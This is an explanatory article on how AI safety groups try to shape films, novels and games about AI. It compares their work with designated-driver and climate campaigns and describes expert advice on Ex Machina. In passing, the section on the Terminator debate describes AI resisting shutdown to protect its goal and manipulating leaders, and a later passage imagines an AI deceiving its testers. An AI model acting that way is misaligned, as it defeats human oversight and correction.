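# How AI safety organizations try to influence screenwriters, novelists and game designers

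## What AI safety organizations want from storytellers

An AI safety organization is a non-profit, institute or funder whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2017, several have worked on fiction as well as research and policy. They make short films, advise screenwriters, run contests for scripts and imagined worlds, and pay other people to tell stories about AI. They believe that most people know the idea of dangerous AI from films, and that films have given them a poor understanding of it.

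The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has paid for much of the documented work. Founded in 2014, it employs more than 35 people in the United States and Europe and campaigns on nuclear weapons as well as AI. In October 2025, according to its newsletter, it was gathering signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced three projects in October 2026: a campaign in which online video creators call for a global slowdown, a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes, and an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, philanthropists and entertainment executives. It says it wants to raise public awareness and increase public pressure for regulation.

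The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. In that research, the public ranked existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

The organizations ask writers for both cautionary tales, which warn of bad outcomes, and hopeful visions, which show good outcomes worth working toward. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures program, wants both. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she argues that people cannot reduce risks they cannot imagine and cannot steer toward a good future they have never pictured.

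### The complaint about the Terminator

When FLI began talking about AI risk, Javorsky told the magazine, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it." In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, a military computer network starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends an android assassin back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother. Javorsky objects that the image gives the machine a wicked character. She says that people asked to picture a powerful AI tend to imagine a schemer with a "Machiavellian soul", but that real systems have no malevolence or human intent.

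The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* identifies three errors in the typical alarming article illustrated with an armed robot. The first is worrying about machine consciousness, since a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car felt nothing. The second is worrying that machines will turn evil, when FLI's concern is that a machine will be very competent at reaching the wrong goal. The third is worrying about robots. A dangerous system would need no body, because with an internet connection it could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders, or pay people to act for it.

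Two terms are central to what AI safety organizations want from storytellers. *Superintelligence* means an AI system that outperforms the best humans across nearly all mental tasks. A pocket calculator outperforms people only at arithmetic, while a superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, planning and persuasion as well. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Futurism's *What is AI?* gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. The car follows the .request literally, without malice, and he arrives covered in vomit and pursued by helicopters, which is not what he wanted.

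FLI fears an AI system that has a slightly wrong goal and is too capable for anyone to correct. Its favorite comparison is to people building a hydroelectric dam, who have nothing against ants but will flood an anthill that is on the site.

Jonathan Nolan, a screenwriter who has written about intelligent machines, says that Hollywood has managed "to inoculate the general public against this question." The remark appears in The Film Collaborative's transcript of *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 2018 documentary that also shows a private FLI dinner. Nolan says filmmakers have cried wolf so often that people have stopped paying attention, and he admits that even discussing the subject on camera feels a little silly. Unlike Javorsky's objection to what the films show, Nolan's concerns repetition and would hold even if every film had portrayed the machines accurately. If he is right, another film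 may not help, however accurate it is.

Scholars also complained about AI stories, which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence reviewed in 2018. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the hyper-aggressive machines of Western fiction with Japanese ones such as Doraemon, a friendly robot cat. The full review, as quoted by RealKM (2019), adds that most AI narratives dwell on matters that are a tiny part of current research or are decades or centuries away. Arizona State University's *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch 'AI Policy Futures'* (2018) likewise describes fiction as recycling the hopes and fears of *I, Robot* and *The Terminator* while the real technology moves on. But the Royal Society and FLI dislike the same film for nearly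 opposite reasons, since the Royal Society wanted better stories to secure public confidence in AI and FLI wants the public to take a danger seriously.

The evidence that the Terminator dominates public thinking is weaker than the complaint implies. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), experts named science fiction as the strongest influence on public perception and cited *The Terminator* more than any other work, followed by HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the interviews recorded experts' impressions of public opinion and did not measure it directly. Javorsky was recalling articles about FLI, and news coverage of AI as a whole looks milder. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites a large study of world media in which most headlines about AI were neutral, though more were negative than positive. *Reporting of screening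 and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* (2020) cites earlier work that found more positive coverage than negative.

The habit of discussing AI risk through films has lasted. In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (2026), journalists responded to a week of warnings from AI company insiders by turning immediately to *The Terminator*, HAL and *Ex Machina* as apt comparisons. Geoff Brumfiel, one of the journalists, took HAL and *Ex Machina* to show that machines can have unintended consequences despite their creators' best intentions, which closely matches FLI's own message.

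Some people who share FLI's fears think the complaint is mistaken. In March 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film it classes all people as a threat, and in *Terminator 2* it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet kills to protect itself, and many AI safety researchers worry about a system that removes whatever might stop it from reaching its goal. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took up the argument in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He said people remember the film differently because the AI catastrophe happens offscreen, while Arnold Schwarzenegger's fights fill the running time. He asked for more popular fiction on the theme, which need not be written mainly to teach, and for less fuss about technical accuracy.

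skluug does concede a good deal. The time travel is absurd, and the war between humans and machines is a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever, so superintelligence is almost missing from the story. This leaves the complaint about malice weak as a reading of the script and stronger as a description of what viewers carry home. The complaints about robots and about the fair fight survive better.

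People who reject FLI's fears also think the Terminator misleads the public. Scientific American's opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the takeover story confuses intelligence with the drive to dominate. It says humans have that drive because they evolved as competing primates, whereas machines did not evolve and need not have a survival instinct. It adds that worry about Skynet distracts from weapons and lost jobs. The usual reply, which skluug gives in a reading of the film, is that a machine needs no instinct to resist a shutdown if being off would keep it from its goal.

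### From idea to audience

A feature film usually begins as a script that a writer hopes to sell, or as an idea that a producer hires a writer to develop. The script is then rewritten, sometimes by several writers over a period of years. Once a funder approves the project (the "greenlight"), a crew shoots and edits the film, and a distributor releases it in cinemas or on a streaming service. In American television, a staff of writers called the writers' room often works out the episodes together, led by a showrunner, who is the head writer and also runs the production.

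Outsiders have the most room to influence a film before it is greenlit, when changing the premise takes only a writer's time. After shooting starts, an adviser can correct a line or a screen display, but seldom the plot. A Stanford workshop paired filmmakers with researchers at the early stage in 2024; Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025) shows John Thickstun, an assistant professor at Cornell, working on a screenplay with the filmmaker Sophie Barthes. Anyone who can pay for a film can also get it greenlit. Google has done this by funding shorts of 15 to 20 minutes through the production company Range Media Partners, as the Los Angeles Times' *Can these short films convince people that AI is a force for good?* (2025) reported. Sean Douglas, who wrote one of the first two, said the commissioners wanted stories that "were not doomsday tales about AI."

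Distributors have a lot of power over whether a finished film reaches an audience. In *To defeat the AI oligarchs, follow the artists* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the novelist Andrea Bartz recounts how Amazon declined to distribute a nearly complete $50 million film about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and how the independent distributor NEON then took it on. Bartz attributes Amazon's decision to fear of storytelling, but she offers no evidence about the motive.

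Fewer people have to approve a novel than a screenplay, but outsiders also have fewer chances to influence it. An author typically works alone, often finishing the book before an agent sells it to a publisher and an editor asks for revisions. An outsider has the best chance of influencing the book while the author is still researching it, or earlier, by offering money. Game developers build a rough playable version, watch people play it, change the rules and repeat, sometimes long after release. An adviser therefore has more chances to help, though the problem is often in the game's rules rather than its dialogue.

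### Four routes of influence

The simplest way to influence a story is to advise its writer. In a consultation, an expert answers questions, and the writer or production keeps control of the story. Some institutions run a liaison program, a standing office that matches writers with experts, usually for free. One example is Hollywood, Health & Society at the University of Southern California.

An organization can also produce its own fiction. It then controls all of the content, but it has to pay for everything and find its own audience. The Future of Life Institute did this with *Artificial Escalation*, which it lists as a fictional film about AI inside the systems that command nuclear weapons. Such a film is an advocacy film if it supports a policy the organization is demanding.

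An organization that offers a prize gives up most of its control over the work. It sets a theme, entrants do the work without any guarantee of payment, and judges choose among the results. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put up as much as $100,000 for a contest in worldbuilding, which means designing a coherent imagined world, including its history and institutions, where stories can be set. With a grant, the organization pays before the work exists, and it may pay an intermediary instead of an artist. FLI's grant notice *University of Southern California* (2023) records $170,000 for Hollywood, Health & Society to educate people about nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI and to encourage positive visions of the future.

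In practice, these routes overlap. FLI's grant supported an office that gives advice, and FLI and that office were also partners in a scriptwriting prize. If a television episode improved as a result, it would be hard to tell which payment was responsible. The influence of retreats, which offer advice before there is a script, is even harder to trace. In September 2026, the philanthropic firm Omidyar Network and the non-profit Pathos Labs took about 40 authors, filmmakers, YouTubers and labor organizers to the Californian coast for three days. Bartz, who was there, describes a mock writers' room in which an award-winning showrunner led participants in inventing futures they would like to see.

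### The argument in four premises

The case for spending money this way rests on four claims.

1. Stories shape what people believe about AI.
2. Existing stories misdescribe the risk.
3. Outsiders can change what studios, publishers and game developers make.
4. The changed stories would leave people with better-founded views.

The first can be true only if stories cause beliefs rather than merely accompany them. People who already distrust machines may be the ones who choose to watch films about killer machines. A fair test would compare similar people who did and did not follow a story, ask them about real AI systems rather than the film, and ask again some weeks later. It would also have to explain why, in Seismic's ranking, the public still puts extinction last after four decades of films about Skynet. This could mean that films persuade hardly anyone, or, as Nolan believes, that they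 have persuaded people to treat the whole subject as fiction.

A critic who says a film misdescribes AI risk has to say whose account of the risk it gets wrong, because experts disagree about whether an AI takeover is possible at all. The errors must also matter and occur in stories that large audiences know. Time travel in *The Terminator* probably fools nobody, but a war that humans can win with rifles might mislead viewers.

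The third premise is about counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention. A consultation has no such effect if the writer would have written the same scene anyway. A prize for a script that no one produces has no effect on audiences. To reach them, a change must survive rewriting, and the work must be financed and distributed. An organization that makes its own film can avoid most of these obstacles, but it must then show that people outside its existing circle watched the film.

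People can become more worried about AI, or come to agree with FLI about a ban, without their views being better founded. A viewer who comes out terrified of armed robots, for example, is more concerned but has learned something false. The premise requires audiences to understand roughly how the harm would come about and to have confidence that matches the evidence, including evidence that points away from catastrophe. The same standard applies to Google's shorts, since a company that would like people to fear AI less can hire the same writers.

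## The model: health and climate campaigns in the writers' room

Health campaigners were working with television writers long before anyone approached writers about AI. They call the method *entertainment-education*, which means placing a public-interest message in popular entertainment to change what people know or do. Campaigners for newer causes often cite the American designated-driver campaign of 1988 as evidence that Hollywood can change behavior.

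### The designated driver

A designated driver is the member of a group who agrees not to drink and drives the others home. Jay Winsten, an assistant dean at the Harvard School of Public Health, took the idea from Scandinavia and set out to make it common in the United States through television. Thirteen Hollywood studios backed the campaign when it began, according to The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program*, and ABC, CBS and NBC also took part.

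Winsten's team made its case in person, spending 25 working weeks in Hollywood and meeting 250 people individually, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project*. The team did not hire a public relations agency because it thought doing so might hurt its credibility. Grant Tinker, a former chairman of NBC, helped recruit an advisory board of well-connected people, and the boards of the Writers Guild of America, West and the Screen Actors Guild endorsed the campaign. Harvard asked writers for help and left them free to refuse. It also kept reminding them of the campaign with billboards on the Sunset Strip, aerial advertising over Malibu's beaches, and posters and table cards for the studios' holiday parties.

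The request was small enough that a writer could meet it with a line or two of dialogue, and the sitcom *Cheers* had a campaign poster on its set. Over four years, more than 160 prime-time programs used the idea, in anything from a passing reference to a subplot. The networks also ran public service announcements, and industry estimates put the donated airtime at more than $100 million a year. Because viewers got the message from both advertisements and stories, nobody can separate the effects of the two.

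The habit spread. In a 1991 Roper poll, 37% of Americans said they had served as a designated driver. Roadside surveys give firmer evidence, because researchers stopped a national sample of drivers on weekend nights and tested their breath. Between 1986 and 1996, the share with any alcohol in their blood fell from 25.9% to 16.9%, while the share calling themselves designated drivers rose from 5% to 24.7%. Two-thirds of the designated drivers in the 1996 survey had drunk nothing. But the 1986 survey came two years before the campaign and the 1996 survey several years after its peak, so other causes could easily have contributed to these changes.

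It is much harder to establish whether the campaign saved lives. *Reduction in Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, shows that alcohol-related traffic deaths fell 25%, from 23,626 in 1988 to 17,699 in 1992, while other traffic deaths fell 8%. (Harvard gives 5% for other deaths because it measures from 1987.) Something was therefore reducing drunk-driving deaths in particular. But these deaths had also fallen by nearly 10% between 1982 and 1985, before Winsten began, and most of the later drop came after 1990, when the campaign was two years old.

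CDC's *Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* lists several other possible causes: stricter laws, more police checkpoints, a minimum drinking age of 21 in every state and lower alcohol consumption, as well as growing social disapproval. In a Harvard Business School case study excerpted by the School of Public Health, Howard Koh and Pamela Yatsko concede that no one can determine how much the campaign contributed without a matched group of people who missed it. Such a group would have been hard to find because network television reached the whole country at once.

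Independent reviewers have been less convinced than Harvard. CDC's *Effectiveness of Designated Driver Promotion Programs to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving is Unknown* summarizes a 2005 review in which a team led by CDC scientists looked for sound studies of mass-media campaigns and found only one, from Australia. There, 13 percent more respondents said they always chose a designated driver, but the researchers found no significant change in how many reported driving drunk or riding with a drunk driver. The reviewers called the evidence insufficient to judge whether such campaigns work. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, notes that the idea could backfire because designated drivers may still drink and their passengers may drink more. Winsten can fairly claim to have spread a phrase and a habit, but he cannot say how many lives that saved.

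### A free call to an expert

The campaign's apparent success brought other advocates to Hollywood. Koh and Yatsko describe groups opening offices there to lobby for messages on subjects such as recycling, and count Hollywood, Health & Society among the campaign's successors. The CDC set up that program with the University of Southern California, in 2001 according to USC Annenberg and in 2002 according to *The Nation's Health*. The agency already had some experience with soap operas. When *The Bold and the Beautiful* gave a character HIV, the network aired the CDC's AIDS hotline number with a key episode, and the storyline contributed to the hotline's largest spike in calls that year, according to the CDC's *Entertainment Education*.

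A consultation usually begins when a writer sends a question. Hollywood, Health & Society tells prospective advisers that its staff then find a suitable expert and arrange a call of 30 to 60 minutes. The writer pays nothing, because grants cover the costs. The expert receives no fee or screen credit, must keep the details confidential until the episode airs, and may not use the call to pitch a story. Sometimes the program brings experts to a whole writers' room, and it held 15 briefings for the hospital drama *The Pitt*. By 2024, it had handled 4,800 inquiries and helped with more than 2,600 storylines that aired (Hollywood, Health & Society, 2024). Its funders have included the Gates Foundation and, more recently, FLI.

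Winsten brought writers a message, whereas this office mostly waits for them to ask questions. Its then director, identified as Buffington in The Nation's Health, said it had "no control over the end product." That restraint probably helps writers trust it. The office can also suggest subjects through panels, field trips, tip sheets and annual awards for storylines it admires. The total of 2,600 storylines shows how often writers accepted help, but not how different their work would have been without it, because a writer who calls about diabetes has usually already decided to write about it.

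Researchers have tested whether some of these storylines affect viewers. In *Evaluating a Minor Storyline on ER About Teen Obesity*, Valente, Murphy and colleagues studied a May 2004 episode of the hospital drama *ER*, on which the office had advised. Doctors treating a teenager for burns from a work accident discover that he has high blood pressure and tell him to exercise and eat more fruit and vegetables. One of the study's three datasets covered a sample of prime-time viewers before and after the broadcast. Viewers knew more than non-viewers about 5 A Day, a campaign to promote fruit and vegetables, and reported healthier behavior after seeing the story. About 24.8 million people watched the episode, so even a small effect per viewer could be large in total, although people may report eating better when they aren't.

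Clearer numbers exist for an earlier *ER* episode, which aired on April 10, 1997, before the office existed. In it, a rape victim learned that a heavy dose of ordinary birth control pills, taken within three days, could cut her chance of pregnancy by 75%. The discussion lasted about twenty seconds. Researchers at the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organization now called KFF, had arranged for one of the show's writer-producers to tell them about episodes in advance, so they could question viewers before the broadcast. KFF's *Documenting the Power of Television* (1997) describes a national telephone survey of 700 regular viewers. *The Impact of TV's Health Content* (Brodie, Foehr and colleagues, 2001) reports that awareness of emergency contraception rose by 17 percentage points in the week after the broadcast. It rose from 50% to 67%, according to California Healthline's *TELEVISION*.

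Kaiser interviewed different people before and after, so the first interview could not have influenced the second group's answers. But comparing viewers with other viewers cannot rule out the effect of news coverage in the same week. Viewers of another *ER* storyline learned about HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, but did not retain the information.

Kaiser later worked with the writers of *Grey's Anatomy* to plant a health fact in an episode. KFF's *Health Content in Entertainment Television* describes how Kaiser surveyed regular viewers one week before the broadcast, one week after and six weeks after. About one viewer in seven knew the fact beforehand, and more than four times as many knew it afterwards, according to Holtz Report's *Evidence Based Television*.

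A specific medical fact in a popular drama can reach a lot of people quickly. The evidence about effects on attitudes is harder to interpret. Hollywood, Health & Society (2025) lists an evaluation that found entertainment storylines were associated with more supportive views of transgender people, but people who were already supportive may have chosen to watch them.

### Climate change as a background detail

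Good Energy, a non-profit that helps screenwriters include climate change in their stories, took direct inspiration from these campaigns. Its *Story of Us* lists the spread of the term "designated driver" among the precedents that impressed the organization's founder, Anna Jane Joyner. In 2018, Joyner advised the political drama *Madam Secretary* on a character inspired by her own work. She started Good Energy in 2019 and later released a playbook for screenwriters. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has a similar program, Rewrite the Future, which encourages film and television writers to tell climate stories and advises them on those stories.

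The playbook offers character profiles, material on psychology and a cheat sheet of 16 ideas. The ideas range from focusing a story on Indigenous communities to having a character choose vintage clothes, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Good Energy Releases Playbook for How Hollywood Can Better Portray Climate*. In TheWrap's *Why Screenwriters Should Keep Climate Change Top of Mind in Their Scripts*, Joyner argues that leaving climate change out of a modern story will come to look as strange as leaving out cell phones, though she does not want every film to be about it.

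To measure how often scripts mentioned climate change, Good Energy supported a study by the Norman Lear Center, the University of Southern California research center that also houses Hollywood, Health & Society. The researchers searched 37,453 film and television episode scripts from 2016 to 2020 for 36 climate-related words and phrases. The center's *Glaring Absence* (2022) reports that 1,046 scripts, or 2.8%, contained at least one of them, and only 0.6% contained "climate change."

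A word count is a crude measure of how often scripts address climate change. The list included "solar panels" and "deforestation," according to Good Energy's *Climate Silence in TV and Film*, so a script could count even if nobody in it mentioned global warming. The search would also miss a drought that was shown but never mentioned. The researchers also looked at context, and in *A Glaring Absence*, Giaccardi, Rogers and Rosenthal found that scripts linked extreme weather to climate change in only 10% of cases.

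Good Energy's other measure, the Climate Reality Check, applies to finished films and resembles the Bechdel test, a check of how films represent women. Feature-length films set on Earth in the present or near future are eligible. A film passes if climate change exists in the story and at least one character knows about it. Neither condition requires dialogue. Veltman (2024) reported for NPR that a character can satisfy the test by silently reacting to a climate headline.

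Researchers led by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, now at Rice University, first applied the check to the 250 most popular films from 2013 to 2022, according to Good Good Good's *A record number of Oscar-nominated films acknowledge climate change this year* (2026). Later checks covered each year's Oscar nominees.

| Films checked | Eligible | Passed | Share of eligible films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 popular films, 2013–2022 | not given here | not given here | 9.6% |
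| Oscar nominees, 2024 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| Oscar nominees, 2025 | about 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Oscar nominees, 2026 | 16 | 5 | 31% |

The shares for the Oscar years come from mxdwn (2026). The only film to pass in 2025 was *The Wild Robot*, an animated film about a stranded helper robot. Good Energy called the 2026 result a record, but the rise since 2024 amounts to two films. Oscar nominees are also a different group from popular films, so the table does not show that the share in popular cinema has tripled. It also does not show what has happened in television, which is likely to supply most of the scripts in a count like the Lear Center's. Joyner has said she hopes 50% of contemporary films and shows will pass by 2027.

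The five films that passed in 2026 earned nearly $1 billion between them, according to The Ethos' *Hollywood Is Finally Facing the Climate Crisis Head-On* (2026). One was *Jurassic World Rebirth*, whose earnings presumably had little to do with climate. The figure suggests that acknowledging climate change need not put audiences off, but it does not establish that Good Energy caused any of the five films to mention it. The check measures only what is on screen, so unlike Kaiser's surveys, it cannot show whether viewers learned anything.

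### How far the comparison with AI goes

Winsten gave his reasons for the campaign's success in HuffPost's *The Designated Driver Campaign*. Most are advantages that an AI safety organization does not have.

He asked viewers to do one specific thing on an evening out with people they knew. Characters could make it look normal by doing it on screen. Koh and Yatsko argue that recycling spread in much the same way because it was sharply defined and easy to show. Climate change is harder to address this way, since buying a vintage jacket does very little about it. Someone worried about superintelligence has nothing comparable to do. They can sign FLI's petition or write to a politician, but a scene of a sitcom character doing so would start to look like an advertisement.

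The *ER* surveys point to the more modest aim of teaching a fact. A show could explain in twenty seconds why a machine that hates no one might still resist being switched off. Kaiser's results give some reason to think viewers would learn this, at least for a while, but much less reason to think they would conclude that such a machine is likely to be built or that governments should ban it.

Medical advisers also benefit from agreement in their field. A writer who asks several competent doctors how emergency contraception works should get much the same answer from each. If she asks AI researchers whether a machine could take over the world, the answer will depend heavily on whom she calls, so the office that picks the expert decides which side of the dispute she hears. Climate advisers are closer to the doctors, because scientists agree that people are warming the planet even though they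 disagree about how bad some of the effects will be. An AI adviser can avoid the dispute by explaining how companies test their systems or what present systems can do, but this leaves out the forecast that most worries the AI safety organizations.

Hollywood already knew that drunk driving was a real problem. It was killing more than 23,000 Americans a year, and Winsten noted that many people in the industry had teenage children at risk or an alcoholic in the family. Climate writers can draw on fires and floods. No AI takeover has happened, so writers have no survivors to interview and no anniversary to mark. They can draw on smaller failures of AI systems, but skeptics dispute the step from those failures to human extinction. Writers also have a personal stake in AI, though for many of them it may be the fear of losing work.

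The designated driver also fitted into scenes that writers were already writing, since characters on *Cheers* were in a bar every week. A superintelligence about to overpower humanity would take over the plot of any hospital drama it appeared in, but climate change can be the main plot of a story without changing its genre. *Landed*, one of the winning scripts announced in NYU Tisch's *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Green Violet Script Call* (2026), is a workplace drama about trainee flight attendants who must choose between their jobs and speaking out after air turbulence causes a fatal accident.

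But this difference is smaller than it first appears, because worry about AI can be a background detail even if an AI catastrophe cannot. A character might have a sister who has just quit an AI company and won't say why, or might read a warning about AI over breakfast and turn the page. Either would pass an AI version of the Climate Reality Check. Joyner's point about cell phones also applies, since a realistic story set today would have people using AI. However, a show in which everyone uses a chatbot and nothing goes wrong makes AI look normal without showing the danger.

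Finally, Winsten had no powerful opponents. Drunk driving gave the alcohol industry a bad name, so brewers and distillers supported him. FLI, by contrast, wants to prohibit something that some of the world's richest companies are trying to build, and Google is already paying for more cheerful films. Before Winsten began, Mothers Against Drunk Driving had also spent eight years building public support and had won tougher penalties, so television was promoting a rule that the police already enforced. AI safety organizations hope that stories will help create the rule, and the designated-driver campaign provides no evidence that stories can do that.

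## Expert advice to writers of AI stories

A screenwriter with a question about AI can call the Science & Entertainment Exchange at 1-844-NEED-SCI. The program, which the US National Academy of Sciences launched in late 2008, connects people who make films and television with scientists, engineers and doctors. It reports more than 4,000 consultations so far. These cover every science, so only some can be about AI, but a writer with an AI story follows the same steps as anyone else.

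### How a consultation runs

Writers start the consultation and choose what to ask. The Science & Entertainment Exchange's *Request a Technical Consult* invites requests at any stage, even from people who have barely started. An expert can check a fact, suggest story ideas, help create a believable scientist, or turn jargon into language an audience can follow.

The Exchange's staff then choose the expert. They sometimes send more than one, because a physicist can't answer questions about biology. A writer who wants to hear both sides of the dispute over AI risk would have to know to ask for an expert from each.

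The conversation is free for the writer. The Exchange tells writers to expect a couple of hours of the expert's time, since experts have day jobs, and suggests that they consider paying for more. Two hours is enough to correct a premise, but probably too little for the expert to follow a script through years of rewriting, when a later draft can easily undo the advice.

If the writer shares a draft, the expert can point out what is wrong with it, but the writer decides which notes to take. The director, the producers and the people paying for the film can later overrule them both. The Exchange accepts this. A "note to self" in National Academy of Sciences slides about the program reads "We are not the accuracy police!"

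Any credit for the expert comes last, and the production decides whether to give it. Rick Loverd, the Exchange's program director, argued in Sloan Science & Film's *The Science & Entertainment Exchange* that getting writers and scientists to meet matters more than whether audiences know about the program. This discretion leaves outsiders few ways to find out what an expert said or whether anyone took the advice.

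The Science & Entertainment Exchange says its goal is to deliver "sometimes subtle, but nevertheless powerful, messages about science", and it wants films to have richer scientist characters. It has also held more than a dozen long-weekend retreats for small groups of filmmakers and scientists. An AI safety organization might want a story in which likeable, brilliant researchers build something that kills everyone. The Exchange would presumably help a writer who asked for help with that story, but it seems unlikely to suggest the idea because it wants science to inspire people.

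The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, funds film grants through several organizations and universities. One of these is SFFILM's *Sloan Science in Cinema Filmmaker Fellowship* in San Francisco. Each year, two projects receive $35,000, a residency and a science adviser while the script is still in development. Applicants must intend to work with advisers and explain what they would want from theirs. The fellows write their own scripts, but the selectors look for projects with realistic science or technology that drives the plot.

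This condition excludes most stories about superintelligence. SFFILM almost never accepts projects that go beyond today's scientific capabilities, which it counts as science fiction. It may make a rare exception for technology about to enter ordinary life. A drama about an engineer who catches a present-day AI system deceiving its testers could probably qualify, but one about the same system taking over the world could not.

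SFFILM also uses Sloan's money to steer writers toward particular subjects. Every other year, a smaller fund offers $10,000 to $20,000 to filmmakers just starting scripts inspired by a sourcebook of science reporting and recent discoveries. An AI safety organization could copy this fairly cheaply by collecting true accounts of AI systems misbehaving and paying writers to start from them. It would then influence the premise and could leave the rest to the writer.

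### What the adviser changed in Ex Machina

*Ex Machina* (2015) is a useful case because both Alex Garland, who wrote and directed it, and his adviser have described their work together. In the film, a young programmer, Caleb, spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, who wants him to judge whether a humanlike robot named Ava is conscious. Ava wins Caleb's sympathy and eventually uses violence to escape.

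Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, advised on *Ex Machina*, but he had influenced the film before he heard of it. Garland told Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that a friend believed no machine could ever be sentient. Garland disliked the idea, began reading about AI to keep up with the friend, and came across Shanahan's book *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, which tries to explain consciousness in purely physical terms. He thought of the film while working through such arguments. Shanahan also said, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that his main influence came through the book. A liaison program would have had no record of this influence because it didn't begin with a request for advice.

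In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), Shanahan recalls that Garland emailed him out of the blue, sent him the script, which was about 95% finished, and met him for lunch. Garland wanted to know whether the script felt right to someone in the field, and Shanahan thought it did. The two met several times during filming to talk about consciousness and AI, and Shanahan corrected a few phrases. He says he "sort of grabbed" the title of scientific adviser and isn't sure he ever officially held it.

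One larger change to the script seems to have come from someone else. Garland had also shown the script to a couple of other people, whom he calls his challengers, and one of them objected to how it used the Turing test. In that test, a judge questions a person and a machine without seeing either and tries to tell which is which. Caleb can see that Ava is a robot, so his sessions with her are not a Turing test. Garland responded by writing a speech that makes the objection part of the story. Ava would pass a Turing test, so Nathan wants to know whether Caleb will feel she is conscious even though he can see she is a machine.

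Shanahan admired this idea when he read the script, and he calls it the Garland test. He says he had no input on how Caleb's sessions with Ava develop. He thinks one of the other readers raised the objection, but whichever expert it was left Garland to work out what to do with it.

After seeing an early cut of Ex Machina, Shanahan told Garland to remove a moment from the ending in which Ava, alone at the top of the stairs, smiles to herself, because he thought it was too human. Garland kept it. Shanahan guesses that Garland thinks of Ava as conscious in the way people are, and that a private smile is evidence for this because she has nobody to fool.

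Another scene would have had the opposite effect on viewers. In the published script, Ava speaks to a helicopter pilot, and the audience briefly perceives him as she does, through sound waveforms and facial-recognition data, an effect the directions call utterly alien. Shanahan saw a rough version in the early cut, but it is not in the finished film. Garland himself cut it, according to Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending*. Shanahan thinks the filmmakers decided it didn't work very well.

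The finished film therefore makes Ava seem more like a person than the script did. AI safety organizations complain that films tend to do this, and here an expert whom Garland admired and had sought out could not prevent it. Garland deliberately chose shots that suited his interpretation of Ava.

Shanahan did get complete control of one detail. While Garland was editing, he showed Shanahan a shot of Caleb's computer and offered to let him replace the junk code in one window. Shanahan wrote a short program that generates prime numbers and uses them to print the ISBN of his book. Viewers found it within about a day of the film's appearance on BitTorrent, and some criticized his coding style on Reddit.

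Garland wanted advice more for the film's sake than to educate the public. He had written *Sunshine*, about a mission to restart the dying sun, without having its science properly checked, and he regretted it. *Ex Machina* was a film of ideas, and he thought it would be worthless if it got them wrong. Someone involved in the financing also judged whether the film was believable. This person accepted the walking, talking robot but doubted that audiences would believe a company could gather data through people's mobile phones.

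Advice about the science also didn't change Garland's opinions about AI risk. He agreed that AI is potentially dangerous and compared it to nuclear power. When Scientific American suggested that the film shows people couldn't control AI systems, he replied that people shouldn't try, because sentient machines would have rights. He was uneasy about an open letter from scientists who had attended a meeting that FLI organized in Puerto Rico that January, because he took the letter to promise that AI systems would do what people want.

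Shanahan may have had more chance to explain AI to the public after the film came out. He joined panel discussions at special screenings and gave many interviews, where he could talk about real systems without fitting them into a plot. When asked what AI film he would like to see, he suggested one about the struggles of researchers, or one like Iain M. Banks's novels, in which people and very advanced AI systems live together happily.

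### Programs aimed at AI stories

Shanahan later worked on a theater project with Nick Payne at the Donmar Warehouse in London, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a film director who wanted his help. Such meetings depend on an artist wanting a particular researcher's help. Organized programs try to arrange them. Most of the recent activity has been workshops, grants and writers' groups, which are less well documented than a finished film.

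At Stanford's 2024 workshop, Stories for the Future, 11 science fiction filmmakers and AI researchers spent a day and a half together, and each pair turned a research paper into a scene (Levent, 2025, *Stories for the Future 2024*). Every scene had to include some form of AI, but it could not be about AI as a threat or about whether an AI system is a person. *Ex Machina* would have broken both rules. The organizers banned these two subjects, the most familiar in stories about AI, because they wanted new ones. The ban also kept participants from practicing how to write a better story about a dangerous machine, which an AI safety organization would usually want from such a workshop.

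Cornell researcher John Thickstun and filmmaker Sophie Barthes worked from his paper on watermarking. A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-written text that lets someone check later whether a person or an AI wrote it. They came up with what Thickstun calls "our goofy watermarking auditors idea". Barthes remembers having about ten minutes to write, though Thickstun is pretty sure it was longer. He told Stanford HAI that he wanted to stay faithful to the technology but could see how easily drama can take priority over accuracy, and that he came away with more sympathy for screenwriters who get things wrong.

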